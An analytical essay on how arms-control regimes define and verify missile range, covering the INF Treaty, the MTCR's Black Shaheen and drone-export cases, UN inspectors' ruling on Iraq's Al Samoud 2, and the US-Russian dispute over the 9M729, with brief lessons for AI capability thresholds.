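The INF Treaty also counted achievable range, but only for cruise missiles and more narrowly. Under Article VII(4), the range of a new ground-launched cruise missile was the maximum distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". As with the MTCR, no test flight was necessary.

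"Until fuel exhaustion" means that the range includes the distance a missile could fly on fuel that a military planner would keep in reserve. The official figure for the Tomahawk allowed for a reserve, so it would have been too low under this clause. The treaty measured distance by projecting the missile's flight path onto the Earth. On a plain reading, a missile that winds along valleys for 600 km to hit a target 400 km away has covered 600 km.

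The drafters did not define "standard design mode". It presumably means flying the missile as its designers intended, at its usual speed and height. For many cruise missiles that means flying low to hide from radar, which burns more fuel. The clause therefore bases achievable range on one prescribed way of flying, whereas the MTCR uses whichever way gives the longest range.

Lewis and Postol estimate that the Tomahawk can fly 1.74 times as far at its most economical as it can flying fast at sea level. If the same ratio held for a smaller missile that could fly 450 km low and fast, that missile could fly about 780 km at its most economical. If low, fast flight were its standard design mode, it would fall below the INF Treaty's 500 km threshold and be legal. By the MTCR's method, its range would be well above that threshold.

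One argument for the narrower clause is that two well-armed rivals can each expect the other to try to shoot missiles down, so the extra distance gained by flying high may be of little use in a war between them. Critics of the MTCR's method similarly object that it counts flights nobody would attempt. But a cruise missile's crew can change its height and speed by editing the flight plan, without altering the hardware. The owner also knows best which mode is standard and has an interest in naming one that burns more fuel, which shortens the stated range. When Russia and the United States later disagreed about the range of the 9M729, they had no agreed definition of the standard mode.

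The treaty gives no reason for treating cruise missiles differently from ballistic ones, but the way cruise missiles fly suggests one. A cruise missile can circle over a test site, or come down early with half its fuel left, and the flight will look much like any other. The MTCR handbook says that a cruise missile's launch is also harder to detect than a ballistic missile's. Each side would have struggled to keep a reliable record of the other's longest flight, and the record would have revealed little about how far the missile could fly.

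### The three rules side by side

The last row applies each method to the small cruise missile above, on the assumption that its longest test flight was 300 km.

| | INF Treaty, ballistic missiles | INF Treaty, cruise missiles | MTCR, rockets and unmanned aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance that counts | Longest flight in a test | Farthest the missile can go in its "standard design mode" | Farthest the design allows |
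| Speed, height and path | As flown in that test | Those of the standard design mode, which the treaty doesn't define | Whichever give the longest range |
| Fuel | Whatever the tested missile carried | Flight lasts until the fuel runs out | Full tanks |
| Payload | Whatever the tested missile carried | Not specified | At least 500 kg for Category I, any weight for Category II |
| Evidence needed | Tracking of test flights | Design data, and a view of how the missile normally flies | Design data |
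| Result of reaching the limit | Ban on the missile | Ban on the missile | Strong presumption against export in Category I, case-by-case review in Category II |
| Range of the example missile | 300 km, if the rule applied to cruise missiles | 450 km | 780 km |

Design data is easier to obtain under an export rule than it would have been for the two INF parties. A firm that wants an export licence has to apply to its own government, which can refuse until it sees the masses, the propellant load and the engine's performance. Soviet officials could not require the makers of the Pershing II to supply such data. Other governments, though, may see only published figures and whatever their intelligence services collect, as the Americans did with the M-11. Their task is harder still with unmanned aircraft, whose inherent capability can be more difficult to determine than a ballistic missile's, according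 to *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*. An analyst can make a fair estimate of a rocket's range from a few masses and an exhaust speed. A cruise missile also requires the drag of the airframe and the engine's fuel consumption at each speed and height, and the analyst then has to search for the most economical combination.

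## Which flying conditions count: the Black Shaheen sale and long-range drones

In the late 1990s, France and Britain agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen. The two governments put its range below 300 km, and the United States put it above 400 km. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the lower figure assumed flight at sea level and the higher one assumed flight at altitude, so both may have been right. The MTCR's limits applied to the range a missile was capable of, but the MTCR did not yet specify which flying conditions to assume when calculating it.

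### A 290 km missile for the UAE

Black Shaheen belongs to a family of air-launched missiles that began with the French Apache, which scatters small bombs over runways. CSIS's *SCALP EG / Storm Shadow / SCALP Naval / Black Shaheen / APACHE AP* gives a range of 140 km for the Apache and 550 km for its successor, which France calls SCALP EG and Britain calls Storm Shadow. Black Shaheen is the UAE's version of the successor and has a stated range of 290 km.

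A British company, GEC-Marconi, was competing for the same contract, and its government read the MTCR limit strictly. FlightGlobal reported that British officials blocked the company's first design because its range was close to 300 km, then cleared a version with a shorter range. The officials believed the first design's range would be too easy to increase, according to the defence journalist Douglas Barrie. People close to some MTCR governments told Barrie that the French offer worried them too, because the Apache was modular and Black Shaheen might be able to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

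France and Britain, which produced the missile jointly, went ahead with the sale. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates their decision to 1997, and Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* reports that the UAE ordered 600 missiles that year. In January 1999, a British minister told Parliament that the government had issued no export licence for the missile or its sub-assemblies, but that it expected to license sub-assemblies for export to France, subject to "suitable technical safeguards" (Hansard, 1999).

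The United States objected to the sale for years. Bolkcom and Squassoni (2002), in *Cruise Missile Proliferation*, told the US Congress that governments had been debating it for four years. They thought a calculation was hard to agree on because cruise missiles can so easily trade payload for range. The UAE received its missiles in 2003.

### How much altitude adds

Governments and manufacturers often quote a cruise missile's range for low flight, but the missile can cover most of the distance at a more fuel-efficient altitude and descend where enemy radar might detect it. SIPRI estimates that this can triple the range.

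Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), which draws on the missile analyst Dennis Gormley, says that Black Shaheen flies at high altitude. If so, the sea-level figure described a flight that the missile would not normally make. CSIS, however, says the related Apache cruises at only 150 metres.

The table below shows how far a missile with a low-level range of 290 km could fly at higher altitude, using three estimates of the gain in range. The first is the American figure for Black Shaheen's range divided by the stated range, and the second is Lewis and Postol's estimate for the Tomahawk.

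| Range at altitude ÷ range at low level | Range at altitude of a missile that flies 290 km low | Low-level range that would give 300 km at altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Black Shaheen) | 405 km | 215 km |
| 1.74 (Tomahawk) | 505 km | 170 km |
| 3 (SIPRI's upper figure) | 870 km | 100 km |

Even the smallest gain puts the missile well over the limit. To satisfy the American method, the manufacturer would have had to cut the low-level range by about a quarter, from 290 km to 215 km.

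Arms Control Wonk mentions reports that the manufacturer, MBDA, reduced Black Shaheen's fuel load, but adds that US Air Force intelligence still listed a range of more than 400 km. Any such cut would be more lasting if MBDA had fitted a smaller tank, because a buyer could top up a part-filled one. CSIS lists the same launch weight for Black Shaheen and Storm Shadow, 1,300 kg, which gives no sign of a large cut, although published weights are often approximate.

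### The payload argument

The sellers had another possible defence, based on payload rather than altitude. Times Aerospace reports that Black Shaheen had a "certified sub-500kg payload", and a missile that could carry only 490 kg would stay out of Category I however far it flew.

But a certificate records the payload the seller has fitted, which may be less than the missile can carry. The Apache has the same length and diameter as Storm Shadow and carries 560 kg of bombs, so missiles of this size can hold more than 500 kg. The Apache's stated range is 140 km, but if it gained as much from altitude as SIPRI thinks possible, it would reach 420 km.

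SIPRI states as a fact that Black Shaheen could carry a 500 kg payload more than 300 km, and a rough estimate supports this. If we assume that the missile carries the same 400 kg warhead as Storm Shadow and flies 400 km at altitude, another 100 kg would add about 8% to its launch weight. That seems unlikely to cut its range by a quarter, to 300 km. The estimate can't prove SIPRI's claim, since a heavier warhead might not fit without taking space from the fuel.

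Before 2002 the MTCR did not define payload, so a manufacturer could count only the explosive warhead and leave out the fuze, the mountings and any decoys.

### What members settled in 2002

MTCR technical experts began serious work on the problem in Berlin in July 2000, and members adopted the new definitions in Warsaw in September 2002. Officials must now calculate the range of cruise missiles and drones by assuming a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and height. Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002) quotes former Pentagon official Richard Speier as saying the wording "closed some very important loopholes". Some members had been calculating range at inefficient heights to make their missiles exportable.

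A government can no longer defend a sale like the Black Shaheen one by quoting the missile's range at sea level. Two officials with the same design data should calculate about the same range, as they would for a ballistic missile. The notes to the definition leave a gap for air-launched missiles, because they don't specify the height and speed at launch. A missile released from an aircraft at 10 km starts with height and speed that it would otherwise need fuel to gain.

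GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found in 2004 that members also still interpreted the rules differently when judging whether a particular missile could be modified to fly farther. One of its examples was BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia was developing with India, which was not then a member. Russia and India gave its range as 290 km, the same as Black Shaheen's and 10 km below the limit, and Russia counted it as compliant. Years later a Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, told an Indian news agency that Russia was "not keen" on selling BrahMos to third countries, partly because its range could easily be extended.

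The flying conditions don't determine how much a buyer can alter a missile before it counts as a different design. A new engine surely makes it a different design, but it is less clear whether an extra fuel tank does.

The definition also didn't oblige any government to refuse a sale, because the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement" (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*). In October 2006, British officials told American officials that an upgrade of Saudi Arabia's Tornado aircraft would probably include Storm Shadow missiles. Arms Control Wonk pieced together evidence of a deal in late 2009, which neither government had confirmed, and noted that hardly anyone protested. CSIS now lists Saudi Arabia among the missile's owners.

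The United States used the same freedom in 2021, when it agreed to supply Australia with Tomahawks, which have a range of more than 1,000 km with a 500 kg payload. Brockmann and colleagues found no MTCR member that had publicly questioned whether the deal fitted the guidelines, though China, a non-member, did.

### Drones that have to come home

Counting the longest possible flight can also cover too many systems. The MTCR treats a large surveillance drone like a cruise missile, and drones are built to stay in the air for a long time. In a SIPRI sample of more than 600 drone types, nearly 80% appeared able to fly more than 300 km, though manufacturers rarely published one-way ranges.

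The American Predator flies at about 80 knots, or 148 km per hour, and can stay up for 24 hours. At that speed it covers 300 km in about two hours and could fly about 3,500 km in a straight line. On a real mission, it may spend most of the day circling over one district, and it is meant to return to base.

Allowing for the return trip would halve that distance to about 1,800 km, still six times the limit. Counting range one way therefore changes whether a drone exceeds the limit only if it can fly between 300 and 600 km one way. For the largest drones, the objection has to be that range and payload are the wrong measurements, because they don't distinguish a reusable aircraft from a missile.

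How much that distinction matters depends on whether buyers would convert drones into missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that some observers expect this, but that RAND, an American research organisation, played down the risk in 2014 and 2018 reports. A slow drone would make a poor cruise missile against good air defences, but it might still spread a chemical or biological agent over an undefended target, which other observers have warned about.

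### Speed as a new condition

The United States gave its MTCR partners a white paper on drone exports in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed moving some Category I drones to Category II if their maximum speed was below an undisclosed value. The proposal defined cruise missiles and excluded them.

It also included a method for determining speed, because the same missile can fly at different speeds. Lewis and Postol's estimates for the Tomahawk include flights at Mach 0.75 and Mach 0.55, which at sea level are about 920 and 670 km per hour. The missile would exceed a limit of 800 km per hour only on the faster flight. Drafters who add speed to a rule have to choose again between the speed at which a system usually flies and the speed it can reach.

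MTCR members decide by consensus, and the proposal stalled mainly because Russia opposed it, according to Brockmann and colleagues. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted a similar change on its own. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, writes that the United States would treat selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km per hour as Category II. His examples are the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it.

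American officials argued that old standards were holding back US manufacturers and leaving allies with inferior equipment while China sold drones freely. Ford, then the assistant secretary of state who had handled the talks, presented the policy in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) as a responsible way of applying the MTCR's presumption of denial. In the 1990s, France and Britain had disputed how far their missile could fly. The US government instead accepted that its drones met the Category I criteria and changed how it treated exports that met them.

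Later policies moved further from a numerical test. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave itself more flexibility on Category I exports, but the Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* notes that this didn't extend to production facilities and technology. On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The MTCR doesn't cover crewed aircraft, so treating drones like them removes most of the effect of a drone's range on export decisions. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu 2025) cites a Reuters report that the decision would make it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones.

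In January 2026 the Commerce Department also eased its controls on some civil drones, including ones with a maximum range of 300 km and lighter payloads, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) reports that a final rule in August raised the flying-time threshold for national security controls on certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours. The rule also dropped a criterion based on how well a drone handles gusts. These controls are separate from Category I, but flying time is closely related to range. At the Predator's speed, a drone covers about 440 km in three hours. The law firm Steptoe explains that the department wanted its rules to reflect current commercial technology, including drones already available from other countries.

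### The cost of changing the rule alone

Critics of the American policy worry more about the precedent than about the drones. In 2020 Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". She also doubted that it would win much business, because demand was shifting to smaller drones that Category I doesn't cover. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that if members relaxed the controls on drones because armies now used them routinely, someone could make the same case for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads.

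Supporters answer that American restraint had not kept large drones off the market. The Washington Institute lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq as buyers of Chinese drones, though it too wants strict safeguards in the new policy. This is a fair point about drones, but it doesn't address Van Diepen's concern, which was about missiles.

It is hard to judge whether the policy has weakened the regime. Brockmann and colleagues describe the international response in 2020 as muted, which might mean that other members didn't mind, or that they expected to want similar freedom. The Storm Shadow sales give the critics some support. According to Arms Control Wonk, people in the trade expected that the Black Shaheen version might become an accepted model for later exports, and the Saudi deal came next.

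The MTCR's achievable-range rule could not produce a single figure for a cruise missile until members specified the speed, altitude and direction of travel. An AI threshold based on achievable performance would also need specified conditions, such as attempts, tools and computing time. A government that dislikes the result then has a reason to attack the conditions, as the United States did when its drones fell into Category I. The drafters therefore also need a way to revise them. The MTCR's only formal way is unanimous agreement among 35 governments, and when that failed, the United States changed its own practice without changing the common text.

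## How UN inspectors judged Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile

Under the MTCR, each government works out the range of the missiles it exports, and other governments can only object. For Iraq, UN inspectors made this judgment. In February 2003, they decided that its Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the Security Council allowed, and they ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq knew the missile better than anyone and argued that it was within the limit, so the inspectors needed strong evidence to answer its objections.

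### A limit of 150 km, whatever the payload

The 150 km limit dates from April 1991, just after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range greater than 150 km, along with the major parts and the factories. Iraq had to declare what it owned within 15 days and accept urgent inspections, including at sites it had not declared. A special commission, UNSCOM, would supervise the destruction. The Council imposed these terms under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without the state's consent. In 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

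The resolution neither defines range nor mentions payload. The Council clarified the limit later in 1991, when it approved a plan for long-term monitoring. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), the plan extended the ban to any delivery system that could fly more than 150 km "regardless of payload". This made the ban an achievable-range rule with no minimum payload, unlike the MTCR's Category I, which sets a minimum of 500 kg.

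Taken literally, the phrase covers a missile fired with no warhead, and few useful missiles would meet the limit that way. The inspectors seem to have been more practical, since UNMOVIC describes establishing a finished missile's range with "a known standard payload". The choice of payload makes a large difference to the range. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's al-Samoud* (2003) cites estimates by Robert Schmucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, for an improved version of the first Al Samoud. He thought it could fly 230 km with a payload of 300 kg and 300 km with 200 kg, which is 30% farther. A missile with the same percentage gain could fly no more than 115 km with the heavier payload if it was to stay within 150 km with the lighter one.

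### Limits that inspectors could measure

UNSCOM had already judged one Iraqi missile by its design. Around August 1991, Iraq secretly began work on the J-1, a missile based on the SA-2, a Soviet air-defence missile. Engineers hid the parts before inspectors visited and said they were working on a different, permitted missile. Iraq admitted to the J-1 only in late 1995. It said it had never meant the missile to exceed the limit and had flown it six times in 1993, to 134 km at most. That range would have been legal under a tested-range rule, but UNSCOM could not check the distances. *The Great Iraqi Missile Mystery* (Cordesman, 2003) quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that the J-1 "as tested, was inherently capable of reaching proscribed ranges".

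By then the J-1 project was over. A missile still in development is harder to judge, because its makers can change the fuel load, the payload and the engine's burn time after any test. UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors could not judge such a missile by range alone and also needed limits on features they could check with little ambiguity.

The simplest limit was a maximum diameter. In 1994 the head of UNSCOM directed Iraq to keep its missiles under 600 mm across, a rule that UNMOVIC describes as applying to liquid-fuelled missiles. For a given length, the propellant a missile can hold grows with the square of its diameter. Widening a 500 mm missile to 600 mm makes room for 44% more propellant, and widening it to 760 mm, 131% more. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, gives a second reason for the limit. Inspectors had judged that Iraq could not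 fit a nuclear warhead on a missile narrower than 600 mm, and the warhead design Iraq was working on before 1991 needed 800 mm.

A diameter limit does not cap range by itself, because a designer can make the tanks longer. UNSCOM also restricted engines. It prohibited Iraq from converting SA-2s or using their parts to hit ground targets, and from testing SA-2 engines modified to burn longer. These rules were far-reaching because Iraq could not produce liquid-fuel engines on its own. For solid-fuel missiles, the inspectors limited propellant mixers to 210 litres, so a large motor needed several batches.

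All these limits are substitutes for range, so they can give the wrong result for a particular missile. A wide missile with short tanks might fly only 100 km but exceed the diameter limit, while a long, narrow one might meet the limit and fly 200 km. The limits are useful because an inspector can check compliance with a tape measure.

Iraq never formally accepted the limits, but it produced no missiles that broke them while inspectors were in the country. In the four years after the inspectors withdrew in December 1998, it developed the Al Samoud 2, which used SA-2 engines and had a diameter of 760 mm, up from its predecessor's 500 mm. UNMOVIC treats this record as proof that the limits had worked. The timing supports that, but Iraq ignored the limits after 1998 even though they still applied, so the inspectors' presence was probably much of the reason it had stayed within them earlier.

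### Flights of 183 km and 161 km

Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 December, Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that, according to Iraq's own data, two missiles, the Al Samoud 2 and the solid-fuel Al Fatah, had flown more than 150 km in tests.

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, gave the Security Council the longest distances on 27 January in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003). The test counts in the table come from USINFO (2003), a US government news service, which reported what Blix had told diplomats that month.

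| | Al Samoud 2 | Al Fatah |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Liquid | Solid |
| Diameter | 760 mm | 500 mm |
| Tests | 40 | 33 |
| Tests beyond 150 km | 13 | 8 |
| Longest test | 183 km, 22% over the limit | 161 km, 7% over the limit |
| Range according to Iraq | Under 150 km when finished | 144 km |

Published counts of the long flights differ. The Los Angeles Times' *'Damning Portrait' of Arms Programs* attributes 13 to the two missiles together. The USINFO count separates the missiles and is more likely to be right, but the difference hardly matters legally. Even if two thirds of the Al Samoud 2's flights stayed within the 150 km limit, the one that reached 183 km still exceeded it.

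Blix told the Council that the two missiles might well be "prima facie cases" of banned systems, meaning the evidence pointed to a violation unless further examination overturned it. He did not treat the long flights as enough to condemn either missile, but he asked Iraq to stop flying both in the meantime.

UNMOVIC later explained why a missile with a range near the 150 km limit calls for expert judgement. Iraq's older Scud-B and Al Hussein missiles could fly about 300 and 600 km, so classifying them didn't require a precise calculation. For a missile near the limit, conditions on the day of a test can determine whether it exceeds 150 km. The tested missile may also differ from the one soldiers later receive. UNMOVIC's *An improved missile verification system* (2007) calls testing the most reliable source of information on performance, but adds that inspectors must verify what was tested,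 including the payload and the capacity of the fuel tanks.

Iraqi officials defended both missiles by telling Blix that they were still in development and that the final versions would fly less than 150 km. Deputy prime minister Tariq Aziz said publicly that there was "no serious violation".

Engineers could have shortened the range by fitting a heavier warhead or making the engine stop earlier, but neither change would have done much to satisfy the monitoring plan. Its range limit applied regardless of payload, and a technician who can set an engine to stop early can usually set it to run longer again. Blix also noted that Iraq had already given some missiles of both types to its armed forces, which made it harder to dismiss the long flights as experiments with unfinished designs.

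### What the experts decided

UNMOVIC's staff assessed both missiles and then asked a panel of outside experts to do the same. The panel met at UN headquarters in New York on 10 and 11 February, with members from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia also nominated an expert, who could not attend.

Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, reported that the experts had unanimously found both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 to be "capable of exceeding 150 kilometres in range", which made the missile illegal. At the time, the American and British governments were preparing to invade Iraq, and the French, German and Chinese governments opposed an invasion. Because experts from all five countries supported the finding, it was difficult to dismiss as a pretext for war.

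The experts also worked from data that Iraq had provided, so Iraq could not easily claim that foreign intelligence services had invented the figures. But a government can falsify its data, as Iraq's record with the J-1 suggests. Inspectors had some means of checking. UN News' *UN maintains focus on missile inspections as probe continues in Iraq* (2003) reports that they watched a static test of the Al Samoud 2 that February. In a static test, the engine fires while fixed to a stand, so observers can measure its thrust and burn time and compare them with the declared figures without a flight.

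By using the word "serious", Aziz also implied that exceeding the limit by 33 km was too little to matter. Richard Speier, the former Pentagon official who wrote the Washington Institute's analysis, answered that a 22% longer range lets an army hide the missile in an area nearly 50% larger and still threaten the same target. The experts did not have to settle that argument, because the rule had no exception for small excesses.

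The experts also didn't have to decide how far Iraq might extend the missile's range, because the existing design already exceeded 150 km. If it had been able to fly only 140 km as built, they would have had to decide how much modification to allow for, as MTCR members did with BrahMos. Speier was worried about future modifications because the missile's wider body had extra room for propellant. He wrote that a two-stage version might carry a 300 kg payload more than 1,000 km. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* reports that inspectors looked for signs of a larger engine, longer tanks or two engines side by side, and found none. They did see some equipment that could have been meant for a booster stage, but had no time to investigate it.

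### The missile that escaped a ruling

The same experts declined to rule on the Al Fatah. They said Iraq needed to clarify its data before the missile's capability could be assessed, and UNMOVIC prepared to ask for the clarification. Inspectors were still putting identification tags on Al Fatahs in mid-March. The inspectors left Iraq before they had the information for a proper assessment, so the missile's status was never settled.

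UNMOVIC does not specify which data the panel lacked, but there are plausible reasons for caution. The longest flight was only 11 km over the limit. The missile's motor required five batches of propellant, and Iraq was having trouble with motors made this way, partly because its raw materials varied in quality. Some motors may therefore have performed better than others, and a flight with an unusually good one would be weak evidence of how far the others could fly. Eight long flights are harder to explain this way.

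A tested-range rule would have been stricter on the Al Fatah. If the Council had copied the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles and set the limit at 150 km, the 161 km flight would have outlawed every Al Fatah immediately. Under the rule it adopted, the Iraqi army kept a missile that had exceeded the limit eight times while the experts waited for better data. An achievable-range rule usually covers more missiles than a tested-range rule, but it can be slower when its administrators insist on a full calculation. Drafters could avoid the delay by treating any test beyond the limit as proof, unless the owner shows that the tested missile was materially different from the ones in service. Administrators would then need the calculation only for missiles whose tests had stayed below the limit.

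Even a missile's designers may not know its range precisely. Iraq declared that it had modified the HY-2, an anti-ship cruise missile with a design range of 95 km, and had flown the modified version in August 2001. Engineers expected it to reach 130 km, but it reportedly flew 150 km, the maximum the Council permitted. The inspectors also ran out of time to check this missile.

### Why Iraq destroyed the missiles

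On 21 February, UNMOVIC directed Iraq to begin destroying the Al Samoud 2 by 1 March. The order included two casting chambers, used to fill motor cases with solid propellant, which Iraq had rebuilt after UNSCOM destroyed them. The experts had judged that the chambers could produce motors for ranges well beyond 150 km. UNMOVIC later reported no evidence that Iraq had used them to make such motors, so here too the inspectors acted on what the equipment could do.

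In a March briefing reproduced by the website Al-Bab, Blix told the Council that Iraq had first tried to persuade him that the missiles were within the limit, then accepted their destruction. By about 13 March it had destroyed 61 missiles and 35 warheads under supervision, according to the IAEA (2003), the UN nuclear agency inspecting Iraq alongside UNMOVIC. That was already more than the roughly fifty missiles Speier thought Iraq had built, though Cordesman had put the total nearer 100. The work was still unfinished on 17 March. The inspectors left, and the invasion began a few days later.

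The inspectors could reach a decision and see it carried out because they had advantages that other judges of missile range have lacked. Iraq was obliged to hand over its design and test data. UNMOVIC also carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites between late November and the end of February, all without notice, and Iraq nearly always let its teams in promptly. When the two sides disagreed about the calculation, a technical panel could resolve the disagreement. Russia and the United States never had such a panel in their dispute over the 9M729.

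An expert panel is the easiest of these advantages to reproduce. A government could convene one to judge an AI model, but its members would have little to calculate from without the data and access that UNMOVIC had. The power to order the destruction of weapons is much rarer. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) calls the UN's experience in disarming Iraq "unique". The Security Council had imposed the obligation to disarm on a state that had just lost a war, and it kept economic sanctions in place while the inspections continued. When Iraq began cutting up its missiles in 2003, it was also facing an invasion. Few governments would sign a treaty that gave outsiders the same authority over their weapons.

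## The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

Unlike the UN experts who judged the Al Samoud 2 from Iraq's own data, the United States relied on secret intelligence when it accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials said Russia had flown the missile in two sets of tests, each of which looked legal on its own. Russia replied the missile could fly no farther than 480 km, just under the 500 km limit. The two governments argued from 2013 until the treaty ended in 2019 without agreeing on the facts.

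### Short flights could not clear the missile

Under the treaty, a cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. If the 9M729 had fuel for 600 km, it would have been over the limit no matter how many times it was tested at 450 km. A single 600 km flight would have been enough to prove this.

The rule for ballistic missiles was looser, because the treaty counted only the distance a missile had flown. Russia originally tested the 9M723, the ballistic missile fired by its Iskander-M system, to less than 500 km, so the missile was legal. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann argues that it can almost certainly fly farther on its most efficient trajectory, especially with a light nuclear warhead.

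Some long flights from land were legal too. The treaty didn't limit cruise missiles carried by ships or aircraft, and their makers might want to test them from the ground first. Under Article VII(11), in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a cruise missile launched from land did not count as ground-launched if it met these conditions:

- It was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode".
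- The launch took place at a test site.
- The launcher was fixed in place and served only for tests.
- The launcher was distinguishable from the launchers of ground-launched cruise missiles.

Satellite images can help check the site and the launcher, but they can't show whether an army will later receive the missile, because that depends on plans a government may keep secret or change.

Those plans mattered because the same design could be legal at sea and illegal on land. Arms Control Wonk's *Russian Cruise Missiles Revisited* (2015) notes that the United States had to destroy the Gryphon, a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, but could keep the Tomahawks on its ships. The Soviet Union had to destroy the RK-55, a ground-launched cruise missile it had tested but never deployed.

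### The American account

Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, set out the case in his opening statement at a press briefing in late November 2018, published by his office as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had begun developing the 9M729 in secret, probably by the mid-2000s, and had given the work to the Novator design bureau. He said Russia began flight tests in the late 2000s and finished them by 2015, first flying the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one.

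| Flights, according to Coats | Innocent explanation | Legal position if both sets of flights used the 9M729 and Russia meant it for ground use |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 500 km, from a fixed launcher | Tests of a missile for ships or aircraft, which Article VII(11) allowed | Illegal, because the exception covered only missiles not meant for ground use |
| Under 500 km, from a mobile launcher | Tests of a short-range ground-launched missile, which the treaty did not limit | Illegal, because the missile had fuel to fly farther |

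Splitting the tests made a violation harder to prove, although both sets of flights would still have been violations. Neither set was proof by itself, so the United States had to show that the missile on the fixed launcher and the missile on the truck were the same type. Coats said that Novator was developing similar cruise missiles at the time, and that Russia probably expected its tests of legal missiles at the same site to help conceal the violation.

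If Coats was right, a government can arrange its tests to hide what a missile can do and still learn nearly everything it needs. Russia would have tested the engine and guidance over long distances from the fixed launcher and used the short flights to check that the missile worked from a truck.

Coats said only that the programme "appeared purposefully designed" to deceive, and the same flights could have a more innocent explanation. Novator might have tested a missile meant for ships, which the army adopted later. The early flights could then have been legal at the time, because Article VII(11) doesn't cover what happens if the owner's plans change. But the finished missile would still have been illegal, because Russia was not allowed to put a missile with a range of more than 500 km on a truck, regardless of what anyone had intended in 2008.

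### Russia's account

Russia at first denied that the missile existed. The United States published the designation 9M729 in late 2017, and according to Coats, Russia then admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could exceed the limit. On 26 November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov called it an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system. In remarks quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he said that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar test site on 18 September 2017, and that it had flown less than 480 km.

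On 23 January 2019 the Russian Defence Ministry held a briefing near Moscow for foreign military attachés and the press. *Russian MoD details 9M729 GLCM* (Fediushko, 2019) reports the explanation given there by Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveevskiy, who commanded Russia's missile troops and artillery. He said that the 9M729 was a version of an older cruise missile, the 9M728, with the same booster, engine and fuel load but a more powerful warhead and better guidance, which made its container 53 cm longer. He said the heavier warhead reduced the maximum range to 480 km, from the 490 km that Russia gave for the 9M728. He also said that every test of a surface-to-surface missile at the test site between 2008 and 2014, except those of intercontinental missiles, had stayed under the treaty's limit.

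Observers could check little of this. The 2017 flight shows that the missile could fly nearly 480 km, but they could not put an upper limit on its range without knowing how much fuel was on board. Matveevskiy pointed out that crews in the field could not refuel the missile because it left the factory in a sealed container, but the dispute was about how much fuel the factory had put in.

The ministry showed the container and a cutaway diagram, but no missile. The War Zone's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system* notes that the banned RK-55 was only about 15 cm longer than the container and had essentially the same diameter. A long-range missile could therefore fit inside, and nobody could tell by looking at the container whether it held one. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away from the briefing, which they regarded as a publicity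 event.

By placing the 9M729 in the Iskander-M system, Russia accepted that the missile was ground-launched, so Article VII(11) could not protect it. Jeffrey Lewis, the founder of Arms Control Wonk, had reached the same conclusion in 2015 from the designation, since "9M" marks a Russian army missile. The United States and Russia still disagreed about how far the missile could fly and whether it had made the long flights that Coats described.

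### Podvig's challenge to Washington

Pavel Podvig, the director of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, thought that American officials should say plainly whether Matveevskiy's statement about the tests was false, since it appeared to contradict Coats directly.

Podvig considered two ways in which both governments might have been telling the truth. First, Matveevskiy's statement might not have covered naval missiles, which were missing from the table Russia showed at the briefing. Russia must have tested its naval cruise missile, the Kalibr, somewhere, and Kapustin Yar was a plausible place. But Coats had said the missile on the fixed launcher was the 9M729 itself, so a Kalibr test would not explain his claim. Second, the long flights might have started from another site. Podvig thought this unlikely, because Coats had placed both sets of tests at the same site and the coordinates on a Russian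 slide were probably the ones the United States had supplied. If the tests had taken place elsewhere, the United States could say so, but he expected it to repeat its general accusation instead.

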